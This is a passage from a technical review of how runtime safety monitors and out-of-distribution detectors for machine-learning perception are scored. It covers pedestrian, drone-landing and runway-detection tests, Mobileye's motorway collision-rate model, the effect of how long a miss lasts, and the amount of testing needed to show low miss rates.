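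The same simplification affects the safety figures. Since stopping takes no time and ends the run, a single alarm before the impact is enough to prevent a collision. In the four or so runs that still ended in a collision, the monitor must have raised no alarm before the impact, but this can't be seen from its average over all frames. An alarm long before the pedestrian appears also counts as preventing the collision. A monitor that stopped the car in the first frame of every run would have a safety gain of 0.15, no residual hazard and an availability cost close to 1.

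Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, replayed recorded drives to avoid rewarding such early alarms. They first let a simulated car drive without its monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. They then repeated the drive with the same actions, but allowed the lidar-based monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Any earlier alarm counted as false. The monitor also had to act early enough for the car to stop before the crash.

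They repeated this for five training stages of the neural network that drives the car, with 2,400 scenarios each. The results for two of these stages in normal traffic are:

| | Less trained network | More trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes prevented by monitor | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

More training made the network a safer driver on its own, but the car with the monitor became slightly less safe. The network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor couldn't prevent. With twice as many vehicles on the road, more training reduced the crash rate by 26% without the monitor but raised it by 18% with the monitor.

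These simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, so the results are weak evidence about a mature vehicle. They do show that developers cannot assume a monitor's safety gain stays the same after they retrain the model. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms never make the car brake in the replay method, so the test cannot show the rear-end collisions that such braking could cause.

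### Which errors count as hazards

The choice of target matters even without a simulator. Guerin and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, which classified 79% of the test images correctly, and added copies of those images with altered brightness. They compared two monitors that learn what the training images of each class usually look like and reject outliers. One uses the classifier's own internal features, and the other uses features from a separate autoencoder. When the target is the classifier's errors, the results are as follows, with the last two columns calculated from the other three:

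| Monitor features | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The autoencoder monitor catches more errors but loses twice as much availability, so the choice depends on how much missed errors and lost availability each matter. When the target is altered brightness instead, the autoencoder monitor has a much higher safety gain than the other monitor. Guerin and colleagues attribute its greater loss of availability to the autoencoder having no information about the classifier's predictions. The last two columns suggest that the classifier's features were no more informative here, because the monitor that uses them rejected wrong and correct predictions at the same rate, as a random monitor would.

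Some errors are also worse than others. A car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 20 km/h drives too slowly, while one that reads a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit may cause a crash. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) tested monitors that use weather, scene, time of day and image quality to predict whether an object detector will miss something in a street image. One test counted any missed object as an error, while the other used the stopped-car scenario of Salay and colleagues and counted only a missed car in the region directly ahead.

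Errors of any kind occurred in 40% to 47% of images, but hazardous ones in only about 0.5%. The neural-network monitor had an availability cost of 0.05 in the first test and 0.77 in the second, where it caught most of the hazardous misses by rejecting most of the images. Salvi and colleagues propose a monitor that learns readable rules. It had a safety gain of 0.0175 for errors of any kind and 0.0 for hazardous ones. They conclude that it can protect against hazardous misses with little loss of availability, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have the same safety gain of zero for hazardous errors and lose no availability.

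The sum of safety gain and residual hazard should be the same for every monitor in the comparison, but it varies, from 0.396 to 0.475 in the first test. The monitors may not all have been scored on the same images.

### When rejecting a good option causes harm

An alarm in a car usually leads to braking, which is often safe, but a drone making an emergency landing has no such fallback. In the third experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a drone over a city has lost track of its position and has to land. A segmentation model labels each pixel of a low-resolution camera image and proposes circular landing sites in which it finds no roads or buildings. The monitor checks each site again at full resolution and rejects any where it finds a road or building pixel. The drone then chooses the least hazardous remaining site. If none remains, it stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

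The test used 70 aerial images and five altered versions of each, 420 in total. The scoring leaves out lost availability, because the only purpose of an emergency landing is to keep people safe.

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Per candidate site | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| By the site chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 |

Per-candidate scoring ignores false alarms, but the drone can't. To score the chosen site, Guerin and colleagues give it 0 if it contains a road or building, and otherwise

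κ + (1 − κ) × (1 − h),

where h is the average hazard of the ground there, from 0 to 1, and κ sets the gap between the worst acceptable site and a forbidden one. Take κ = 0.5 and a lawn with h = 0.1, which scores 0.95. If the monitor wrongly rejects the lawn and the next best site has h = 0.6, the score falls to 0.70. If there is no other site and the parachute comes down on a road, it falls to 0. On such images the safety gain is negative.

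The two safety gains in the table are probably on different scales. The per-candidate figures sum to 1, which would mean every site the model proposed was unsafe. They are more likely shares of the unsafe sites alone, so 0.805 is a recall. The comparable figure for the chosen site is 0.108/(0.108 + 0.212), or 34%. The monitor therefore rejects about 80% of unsafe sites but removes only about a third of the hazard.

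### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues used the simple proportions in 2026 to test monitors for a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Its object detector, a small version of YOLOv5, was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. A box had to overlap the runway with an intersection over union of at least 0.7 to count as correct. The three monitors look for different problems:

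- The landing-cone monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation are within the operational design domain. It uses other sensors instead of the image.
- The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor, a variant of Outside-the-Box, compares the object detector's internal values with those recorded for correct detections in training.

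The last column below is calculated from the safety gain and the availability cost.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Landing cone + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
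| Landing cone + model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD + model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors reject about half of the wrong predictions, but also 39% of the correct ones. Leaving out any one of them lowers the safety gain by a similar amount, 0.023 to 0.026. The effect on availability varies more. Leaving out either the landing-cone or the OOD monitor raises availability by about 0.11, while leaving out the model-scope monitor raises it by only 0.036.

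Monitors that rejected images at random would also show nearly additive gains, the pattern that Dario and colleagues see as evidence that these monitors complement each other. Because 20.2% of predictions are wrong, 20.2% of random rejections would be justified, and the share for the landing-cone and OOD monitors is barely higher. All three monitors together reject 40.8% of images, for a safety gain of 0.097. Rejecting that many at random would give a gain of 0.082.

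This comparison is a little unfair to the landing-cone monitor. The monitor rejects images from positions where the system was never meant to work, and its availability cost rises each time the object detector is right about one of them. A mission reward that gave no value to those correct predictions would remove this increase.

The OOD monitor should do better on unusual images, so the study also tested it on images with added blur, fog, noise or brightness, at three strengths each. With the strongest noise, the object detector was wrong on 82% of images and the monitor rejected all of them. With the weakest noise, the object detector was right on 68% of images, but the monitor rejected almost every image. Medium frosted blur raised the share of wrong predictions to 39%, yet the monitor rejected only 19% of images, the same share as without blur. The four properties the monitor measures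 apparently change little under this kind of blur.

Dario and colleagues accept high rejection rates for corrupted images, which they expect to be rare, but still consider the monitored system's availability too low for deployment. Their figures, like the per-frame scores in the pedestrian test, describe single images. The share of landings the system would abandon depends on how many consecutive images it can do without, so an availability cost of 0.311 does not mean that it would abandon 31% of them.

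### How much depends on the rewards

All of these results depend on the reward functions the evaluators chose. In the pedestrian test, much of the lost availability comes from the rule that braking ends the run, and the drone's scores depend on κ. Critics could reasonably say that the metrics measure the evaluator's assumptions as much as the monitor.

Guerin and colleagues reply that every evaluation makes such assumptions, usually without stating them. Scoring a monitor by the errors it detects assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Scoring it by the OOD inputs it detects assumes that the model can be trusted on all familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones. Writing these assumptions down as reward functions lets engineers compare them with the system's safety requirements.

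This is a good argument for stating the rewards, but stated rewards can still be wrong. Readers also need to know whether a different choice would change the conclusion. The pedestrian test compares two very different scoring methods, but it does not vary the braking rule, for example by letting the car drive on after a false alarm.

Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulation exposed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed, which supports testing the whole system. But the simulator is a separate source of doubt, because they also warn that real environments contain threats that simulators leave out. They describe the effect of perception errors on the safety of a whole system as an unsolved problem.

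One way to test the influence of the rewards is to calculate where the verdict changes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, do this for simulated robot arms. When a monitor raises an alarm, the arm stops, resets and tries again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of the time a typical successful attempt takes at 0.1. With p as the share of attempts that fail, the monitor is worth using only if its false-alarm rate is below

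p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failed attempt) / (cost of a false alarm).

In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed, or 0.159 failures per success. A monitor that raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress saved an average of 0.079 per failure by cutting hopeless attempts short. Each false alarm lost 1.24 because the arm had to restart a task it would have completed. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 0.159 × 0.079/1.24, or about 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at only about 3%.

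The monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons across five detection and timing metrics, including versions of AUROC, but none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set was clearly better on cost than never intervening. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the costs rather than measuring them. However, the no-progress monitor still did worse than never intervening when they varied the cost of time between 0.05 and 0.5. When the arm responded to an alarm with a scripted recovery attempt instead of a reset, the monitors' extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, although none became clearly worthwhile in the main tests.

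Every failure in these tests was a timeout, so stopping early could save only time. Where a failure can injure someone, stopping early saves much more per failure, so a much higher false-alarm rate is acceptable.

The same approach works for the runway monitors. Let w be the harm of accepting one wrong prediction, measured in wrongly rejected correct ones. A set of monitors then has a net benefit of w × safety gain − availability cost. Rejecting every image is also an option, with a safety gain of 0.202 and an availability cost of 0.798. On the uncorrupted images, the best choice for each value of w is:

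| Harm of an accepted error, w | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | No monitor |
| 1.7 to 4.0 | Model scope |
| 4.0 to 4.6 | Landing cone + model scope |
| Above 4.6 | Reject every image |

Combining all three monitors is not the best choice at any value of w, although it comes within rounding error of the best at about 4.6. An accepted error during landing is probably far worse than five unnecessary rejections. If so, the aircraft should not use this object detector at all, with or without these monitors. Including corrupted images would help the OOD monitor, but how much depends on how often such images occur in real landings.

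## From missed detections to collisions per hour on the motorway

The runway monitors' scores are shares of test images, but a safety case needs a rate per hour of operation. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), by Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and the automated-driving company Mobileye, derives such a rate for motorway driving. MTBF is the mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. The model has no OOD detector, but it shows how many dangerous misses per hour are acceptable, and an OOD detector would have to help keep misses within that limit.

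### Errors that can cause a collision

Oboril and colleagues narrow down the errors that matter in three steps:

1. A Type I error makes the scene look more dangerous than it is, such as a phantom obstacle. A Type II error makes it look less dangerous, such as a missed car.
2. An error is safety-relevant if it changes the planning software's decision, so that the car makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one.
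3. A safety-relevant error is severe if it can cause a collision with severe or fatal injuries, the classes S2 and S3 in ISO 26262. As a rough guide, this means a speed difference of more than 30 km/h at impact.

To find safety-relevant misses in recordings, they compare the perceived and real distances to the vehicle ahead with a minimum safe distance. That minimum comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving. An error counts if

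perceived distance > safe distance > real distance.

Suppose the safe distance is 60 metres and the detector misses a car 40 metres ahead. The perceived distance is then infinite, so nothing triggers the planner to brake. This miss counts because the car is within the safe distance, but a miss at 90 metres would not.

### The situation factor

A severe miss causes a collision only in a dangerous situation, so the basic formula is

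collision rate = rate of severe errors × probability of a dangerous situation,

and the MTBF is the inverse of the collision rate. The full model applies this to each type of error, speed range and kind of driving, and adds up the results.

Oboril and colleagues used HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, for the probabilities. They consider a missed detection dangerous if the vehicle ahead is slowing down, or if the car is less than five seconds from hitting a vehicle that is accelerating or holding its speed. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

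| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1 | | 0.199 |

About one severe miss in five therefore leads to a collision in this model. The paper's later results use an overall factor of 0.199, although the paper once gives it as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range. The middle range contributes 57% of collisions because cars spend most of their time in it, but the paper names the slowest range as the main source. The slowest range is the most dangerous per hour driven.

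### The tolerable rate of severe misses

The target comes from human drivers. In 2019, German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one every 130,000 hours, which Oboril and colleagues round to 10⁵ hours. An automated car with the same MTBF may have 10⁻⁵ such collisions an hour, so its rate of severe misses may be at most

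10⁻⁵ / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one in 20,000 hours. To be ten times safer than human drivers, the car could have only one in 200,000 hours.

This calculation assigns the whole accident budget to missed vehicles in lane-following traffic. The budget must also cover other errors, including planning errors, which the model assumes a separate safety layer prevents. If only a tenth of the budget were assigned to missed vehicles, the limit would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

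### A lidar detector tested on 1.4 hours of driving

Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, from measured misses to an MTBF. They tested PointPillars, the lidar object detector that Salay and colleagues used, on the Lyft dataset. It has 25,200 frames at five frames a second, or 1.4 hours. They found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total.

Counting every frame as a separate miss gives 17/1.4 = 12.1 misses an hour. The paper gives this rate as 12.1 per second, but its final result is consistent with the hourly figure. Multiplying by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions an hour and an MTBF of about 1,490 seconds (0.4 hours), compared with 1,523 seconds in the paper.

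PointPillars is an academic detector that finds about 90% of objects, and a production car would combine several kinds of sensor. The dataset is also small. The three misses, counted as events, amount to 2.1 an hour. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 6.3 an hour, and even its lower end is almost 9,000 times the tolerable rate.

The definition of a severe miss was deliberately strict. The Lyft data don't include detailed speeds for other vehicles, so Oboril and colleagues assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. The misses in some of the 17 frames may therefore have been harmless.

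### Adding an OOD detector to the calculation

Suppose an OOD detector catches 95% of these severe misses, and the car avoids a collision after every alarm. This example is not from the paper.

| | Counted as frames | Counted as events |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misses per hour | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| Left after catching 95% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Multiple of the tolerable rate | 12,000 | 2,100 |

To reach the target with this lidar detector, the OOD detector would have to catch 99.9996% of the missed frames, or 99.998% of the events. A recall of 95% reduces the rate of uncaught severe misses by a factor of 20, which would be enough only if the perception system alone had no more than one severe miss per 1,000 hours. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from the perception system.

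A detector with 95% recall on frames can also have a different recall on events. If it flags 16 of the 17 missed frames, all three events receive an alarm unless the unflagged frame was an entire event. But an alarm in the last frame of a miss may come too late for the car to brake. A useful count of caught events would include only those where the alarm left enough time to avoid the collision.

### Why recall has to be measured on hazardous misses

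The 95% in this illustration is a share of severe misses. Benchmarks report a share of OOD images or boxes, and even a test on missed objects would mostly measure harmless cases. Suppose a perception system misses 1,000 objects an hour, and 12 of those misses are severe. A monitor that catches 950 of the 1,000 has a recall of 95%, but all 12 severe misses could be among the 50 it doesn't catch.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimate how many misses matter by calculating how hard the car would have to brake to avoid each missed object. For a stationary object straight ahead, the required deceleration is

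v² / (2(R − v × t)),

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a stopped vehicle 120 metres ahead requires 4.1 m/s². If the detector misses it for another two seconds, the distance shrinks to 60 metres and the requirement rises to 8.8 m/s², close to the limit of 10 m/s² that they assume for emergency braking.

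They applied the measure to three perception systems on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. Between 70% and 84% of missed objects never required braking at more than 2 m/s², while 21% to 24% of missed cars required at least 4 m/s². But about 90% of those cars were more than 1.75 metres to the side of the recording car's path, and half of them were more than 20 metres to the side. So only about 2% of missed cars were both in the path and close enough to require hard braking. A monitor that caught every missed car except these would have a recall of 98%.

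The 2% is uncertain. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if the system places it more than two metres from its true position, although a planner might tolerate such an error. They recommend their measure for finding failures worth examining, but not for certifying a system.

In tests by Salvi and colleagues, a decision-tree monitor had lower recall for hazardous misses than for all misses. It rejected about 40% of images whichever target they scored it on. Their safety gains and residual hazards imply that it caught 47% of the images with any missed object, but only 23% of those with a missed car directly ahead. The published proportions imply that there were only 13 such images, of which it caught three, so the difference could be chance. A safety case would need many more hazardous misses to estimate the monitor's recall for them.

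Recall may also be lower on the misses that matter, because some monitors use the same internal signals as the perception system, and an object that the system overlooked may leave only a weak trace in them. Xiong and colleagues found that, at a low false-alarm rate, their collision monitor was worse at recognising a coming collision when the driving program had missed the other vehicle. It still caught some of these collisions, so the signals contained some information about undetected objects.

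### Is a miss independent of the danger?

Multiplying the miss rate by 0.199 assumes that severe misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. This is doubtful because a miss is, by definition, safety-relevant only if the vehicle ahead is closer than the safe distance, so the miss rate already depends partly on how dangerous the situation is. The second factor should be the probability of a dangerous situation given such a miss, which is probably higher than the average over all motorway driving.

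That probability cannot exceed 1, so the correction can raise the collision rate at most fivefold. A fivefold increase would lower the tolerable rate of severe misses from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. This hardly matters for the lidar example, but it would matter for a system close to the target.

Weather can also link the two factors. Suppose it rains during a tenth of all driving, and rain makes misses ten times as frequent and dangerous situations twice as likely. Multiplying the overall averages gives a collision rate 28% too low. The full model can avoid this by treating rain as a separate kind of driving with its own miss rate and situation factor, but that requires enough data from rainy drives. Oboril and colleagues use one miss rate for all conditions in their example.

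Salay and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring misses within the dangerous scenario. They split the miss rate by conditions that affect perception, such as crowded scenes or rain, and weight each condition by how often it occurs within the scenario. They point out that poor visibility is more likely when the road is slippery, so its overall frequency can be the wrong weight. But this method requires test data from every combination of scenario and condition.

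Another problem is that the two factors come from different recordings. The lidar example takes its misses from city streets (Lyft) and its traffic situations from motorways (HighD), because Oboril and colleagues found no public motorway dataset large enough for testing perception. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also multiplies the frequency of a triggering condition by the probability of hazardous behaviour under it, and allows a different method for each estimate. But it requires developers to show that the result is still valid when they add another dataset, and nobody has shown this for Lyft combined with HighD.

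The 0.199 figure also describes human drivers. An automated car would spend less time in dangerous situations if it kept longer gaps, and more if other drivers often cut in front of it.

### Counting frames or counting misses

Oboril and colleagues treat every frame as a new situation, so a miss lasting 500 frames counts the same as 100 misses of five frames each. They acknowledge that the two differ in practice and plan to include duration in later work. The result also depends on the sensor's frame rate. At ten frames a second instead of five, the same three misses would last 34 frames, and the MTBF would halve with no change in how the car drove.

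The figures of Salay and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They treated a crash as requiring 14 missed frames, and their bound for the stopped-car scenario was about 0.008 crashes an hour. If one missed frame were enough, almost every approach to a stopped car would count as a crash, and the bound would be about 79 an hour, roughly 10,000 times as high. Salvi and colleagues apply this safety-case template to their own camera-based detector, but they use the single-frame miss rate in place of the probability of a dangerous sequence. Their bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame would mean about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames a second.

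Assuming that frames are independent can cause the opposite mistake. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) calculates the probability of a collision as (1 − P)ᵐ, where P is the probability of detecting the object in one frame and m is the number of frames before the collision becomes unavoidable. PointPillars finds about 90% of objects, and with P = 0.9 the probability of six misses in a row is one in a million. At that rate, 25,200 frames with one vehicle ahead would have only about a 2% chance of containing such a run. But the three severe misses lasted 17 frames in total, so at least one lasted six or more, and misses evidently tend to persist from one frame to the next.

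Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, represent this persistence with a model that switches between "detected" and "missed". The model has separate settings for the share of time spent in each state and the average time before a switch. In a simulator, they used it to remove objects from the input to Apollo, an open-source driving program.

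A similar model shows how the length of misses affects the lidar example. The 12.1 missed frames an hour add up to 2.4 seconds of missed detection. If the lengths of misses are exponentially distributed with mean L, a fraction exp(−T/L) of them last longer than T. The table keeps the total at 2.4 seconds an hour and varies L.

| Average length of a miss | Misses per hour | Longer than 0.4 s, per hour | Longer than 2 s, per hour |
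|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 s (as observed) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| 3 s | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

Many short misses are worse than a few long ones if a miss of 0.4 seconds can cause a collision, but the long ones are worse if it takes a miss of two seconds. The number of missed frames is the same in every row, so it cannot show which system is safer.

### How long a miss has to last

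Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, derive this critical duration from the car's dynamics. STEAM models how errors over time lead to hazards. Its central concept is the hazardous error pattern, which describes the error sequences that can cause dangerous behaviour. MoSAFE, the method for finding these patterns, works backwards from the collision through the planner, the tracker and the object detector, identifying at each stage which input errors could produce the dangerous output.

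In their example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) should brake gently for a stopped vehicle and come to rest five metres behind it after 15 seconds. A missed detection interrupts the braking. The car can make up for a short interruption by braking harder afterwards, at up to 8 m/s².

| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Worst possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
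| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 (no injuries) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

These are worst cases, with one continuous interruption at the most dangerous moment. The same total interruption time is less harmful when it is split up. In one example, two interruptions totalling four seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, while a single interruption of 2.39 seconds was enough for the same impact speed. At ten frames a second, missing fewer than 19 frames out of 150 cannot cause a collision in this scenario, however the missed frames are distributed.

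Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method by injecting consecutive misses into a complete driving program in a detailed simulator, with 100 runs for each number of misses. For that program's settings, the method predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe, including nine that the tracker bridges. In simulation, 23 missed frames caused no collisions, 24 caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one in every run. The prediction was cautious mainly because it assumed that the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it loses sight of the obstacle.

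They propose limiting the probability that the detector misses the vehicle in 24 or more of 56 consecutive frames, the time the car takes to stop. Developers need continuous recordings to measure this, whereas they can measure a miss rate per frame on unconnected images. An OOD detector would need the same kind of test, because its task in this scenario is to raise an alarm before the 24th missed frame.

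The limit of about two seconds does not carry over to motorway traffic. In motorway simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car's perception system lost the vehicle it was following for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The control software treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. A tracker that retained the vehicle while it was undetected might have prevented some of these collisions.

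The three severe misses in the lidar example lasted 1.1 seconds on average, and the longest lasted between 1.2 and 3 seconds. At least one was long enough to be dangerous under the 0.4-second limit, but possibly none was under the two-second limit.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a collision model that accounts for how long hazards last. A hazard, such as a braking vehicle, begins, lasts for a random time and ends. The car may detect it in time, detect it late or overlook it. On an open road at more than 15 m/s, an overlooked hazard leads to an accident or a late detection after 0.8 seconds on average, but some hazards end before either happens. The model also allows for accidents after a timely detection, for instance when another vehicle cuts in too closely. It needs more data than a single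 miss rate, including how long the perception system overlooks hazards at each speed and on each type of road.

### Collisions caused by needless braking

An OOD detector that makes the car brake reduces Type II errors but adds Type I errors. Oboril and colleagues leave Type I errors out of their motorway example because a false alarm is dangerous only if it causes emergency braking for more than a second. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm can cause a severe collision only if the following vehicle is less than 20 metres behind.

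This simplification is reasonable for an object detector that rarely reports phantom obstacles. It is less reasonable for a car whose OOD detector is set to a typical benchmark threshold, because the detector could raise hundreds of false alarms an hour. If the car made one needless emergency stop an hour and more than one in 100,000 of those stops ended in a severe collision, these collisions alone would exceed the whole accident budget of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A gentler response, such as easing off the accelerator, would make each false alarm less dangerous, but it would also prevent fewer collisions than the illustration above assumes.

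False obstacles also matter more away from the motorway. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and injected perception errors into about half of them. Phantom objects significantly increased the odds of a collision, as did missed objects, blind regions and delayed information. A collision rate for city driving would therefore need separate terms for misses and false alarms, each with its own probability of a dangerous situation.

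## How much testing a low miss rate requires

Oboril and colleagues' motorway model allows 5 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses an hour. A safety case also needs evidence that the car stays below that limit, and gathering it requires a great deal of driving because such misses are so rare.

### Hours without a failure

Suppose severe misses occur independently at a constant rate r. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−rT). After a test without a miss, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives

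T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r.

For a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, T is about 60,000 hours, or almost seven years of continuous driving. The 1.4 hours of recordings in the lidar example could have shown only that the rate was below about two an hour, even if the detector had missed nothing.

A single miss raises the requirement to about 95,000 hours. The table also shows how often a good system would pass each version of the test.

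| Severe misses allowed | Hours needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,900 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 94,900 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 125,900 | 39% | 97% |

A system twice as good as required would fail the shortest test more than three times out of four. The developer must also choose the row in advance. Someone who plans for 59,900 hours, sees one miss and continues to 94,900 hours gets two chances to pass, so the confidence falls from 95% to about 92%.

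*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. It estimates the failure rate as (failures + 1) / hours, so 2,000 hours without a failure give 5 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, a third of the 95% bound from the same test. The formula gives an average over the plausible rates, which suits the paper's purpose, calculating the expected number of injuries. By this formula, 20,000 hours without a failure would be enough for the motorway limit, but the probability that the true rate is below the limit would be only 63%.

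BMW's engineers feed recorded sensor data through each new software version and compare its output with the true positions of objects, so they don't have to drive all these hours again. Developers who see the results repeatedly may start tuning the software to those recordings, so Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data.

### The cost of direct testing for fatal accidents

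*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how much direct testing would be needed if the target were based on fatal accidents on German roads. It gives a low and a high value for each assumption. The test distances below are calculated from these values.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident with human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
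| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the accepted risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Test distance | 15 billion km | 23 trillion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Labelled frames | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Labelling cost per frame | €0.775 | €22.50 |
| Total labelling cost | €1.16 trillion | €518,000 trillion |

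Germany's GDP in 2019 was €3.5 trillion. Gottschalk and colleagues describe several of the factors as ad hoc, and the high total is over 400,000 times the low one, so the only robust conclusion is that direct testing is infeasible.

Driving even the low distance at 100 km/h takes 150 million hours, 2,500 times as long as the 60,000 hours above. Four choices account for the difference. Fatal accidents in this estimate are 25 times rarer per hour than the severe and fatal accidents in the motorway target. Gottschalk and colleagues also require a tenfold improvement on human drivers and allot only half of the accepted risk to perception. The 60,000 hours are for severe misses, and only about one in five of those leads to a collision.

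With the cheapest labelling assumptions, 60,000 hours of driving at 100 km/h would produce 600 million frames and cost about €465 million to label. Gottschalk and colleagues reject the much cheaper option of labelling only the frames that look dangerous, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that people considered harmless.

### Testing redundant channels separately

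Using two perception channels in parallel could reduce the amount of testing required, provided the car fails to detect a road user only when both channels do. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities, so each channel only has to meet the square root of the limit. In the low scenario, the limit is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre and its square root is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Each channel then needs about 260,000 km of testing, and the total falls from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million.

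If the failures have a correlation of ρ and each channel fails with a small probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

ρ × p + p².

The first term dominates unless ρ is about as small as p. With a correlation of 0.01, separate testing reduces the number of frames needed by at most a factor of 100, to at least 15 billion. With a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the number by at most a factor of two.

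Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving that the two channels' failures are weakly enough correlated takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. Evidence about the correlation comes from cases where both channels fail. Those cases are rare, which is also why direct testing needs so much data.

In their experiments, correlations were far above 0.01. Two networks that classified handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71 when they shared training data and 0.58 when they did not. For CIFAR-10 photographs, separate training data lowered the correlation from about 0.73 to 0.65. Using different architectures had almost no effect. When five networks were given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, a rough imitation of different sensors, the average correlation fell to about 0.25.

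On CIFAR-10, the correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Even for networks with different architectures and training data, it was 0.99 for the most confident eighth of the images and 0.23 for the least confident eighth. Few errors occur on the most confident images, but an OOD detector based on confidence would be unlikely to flag those errors. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that one can infer little from small image sets about cameras, lidar and radar on a real car.

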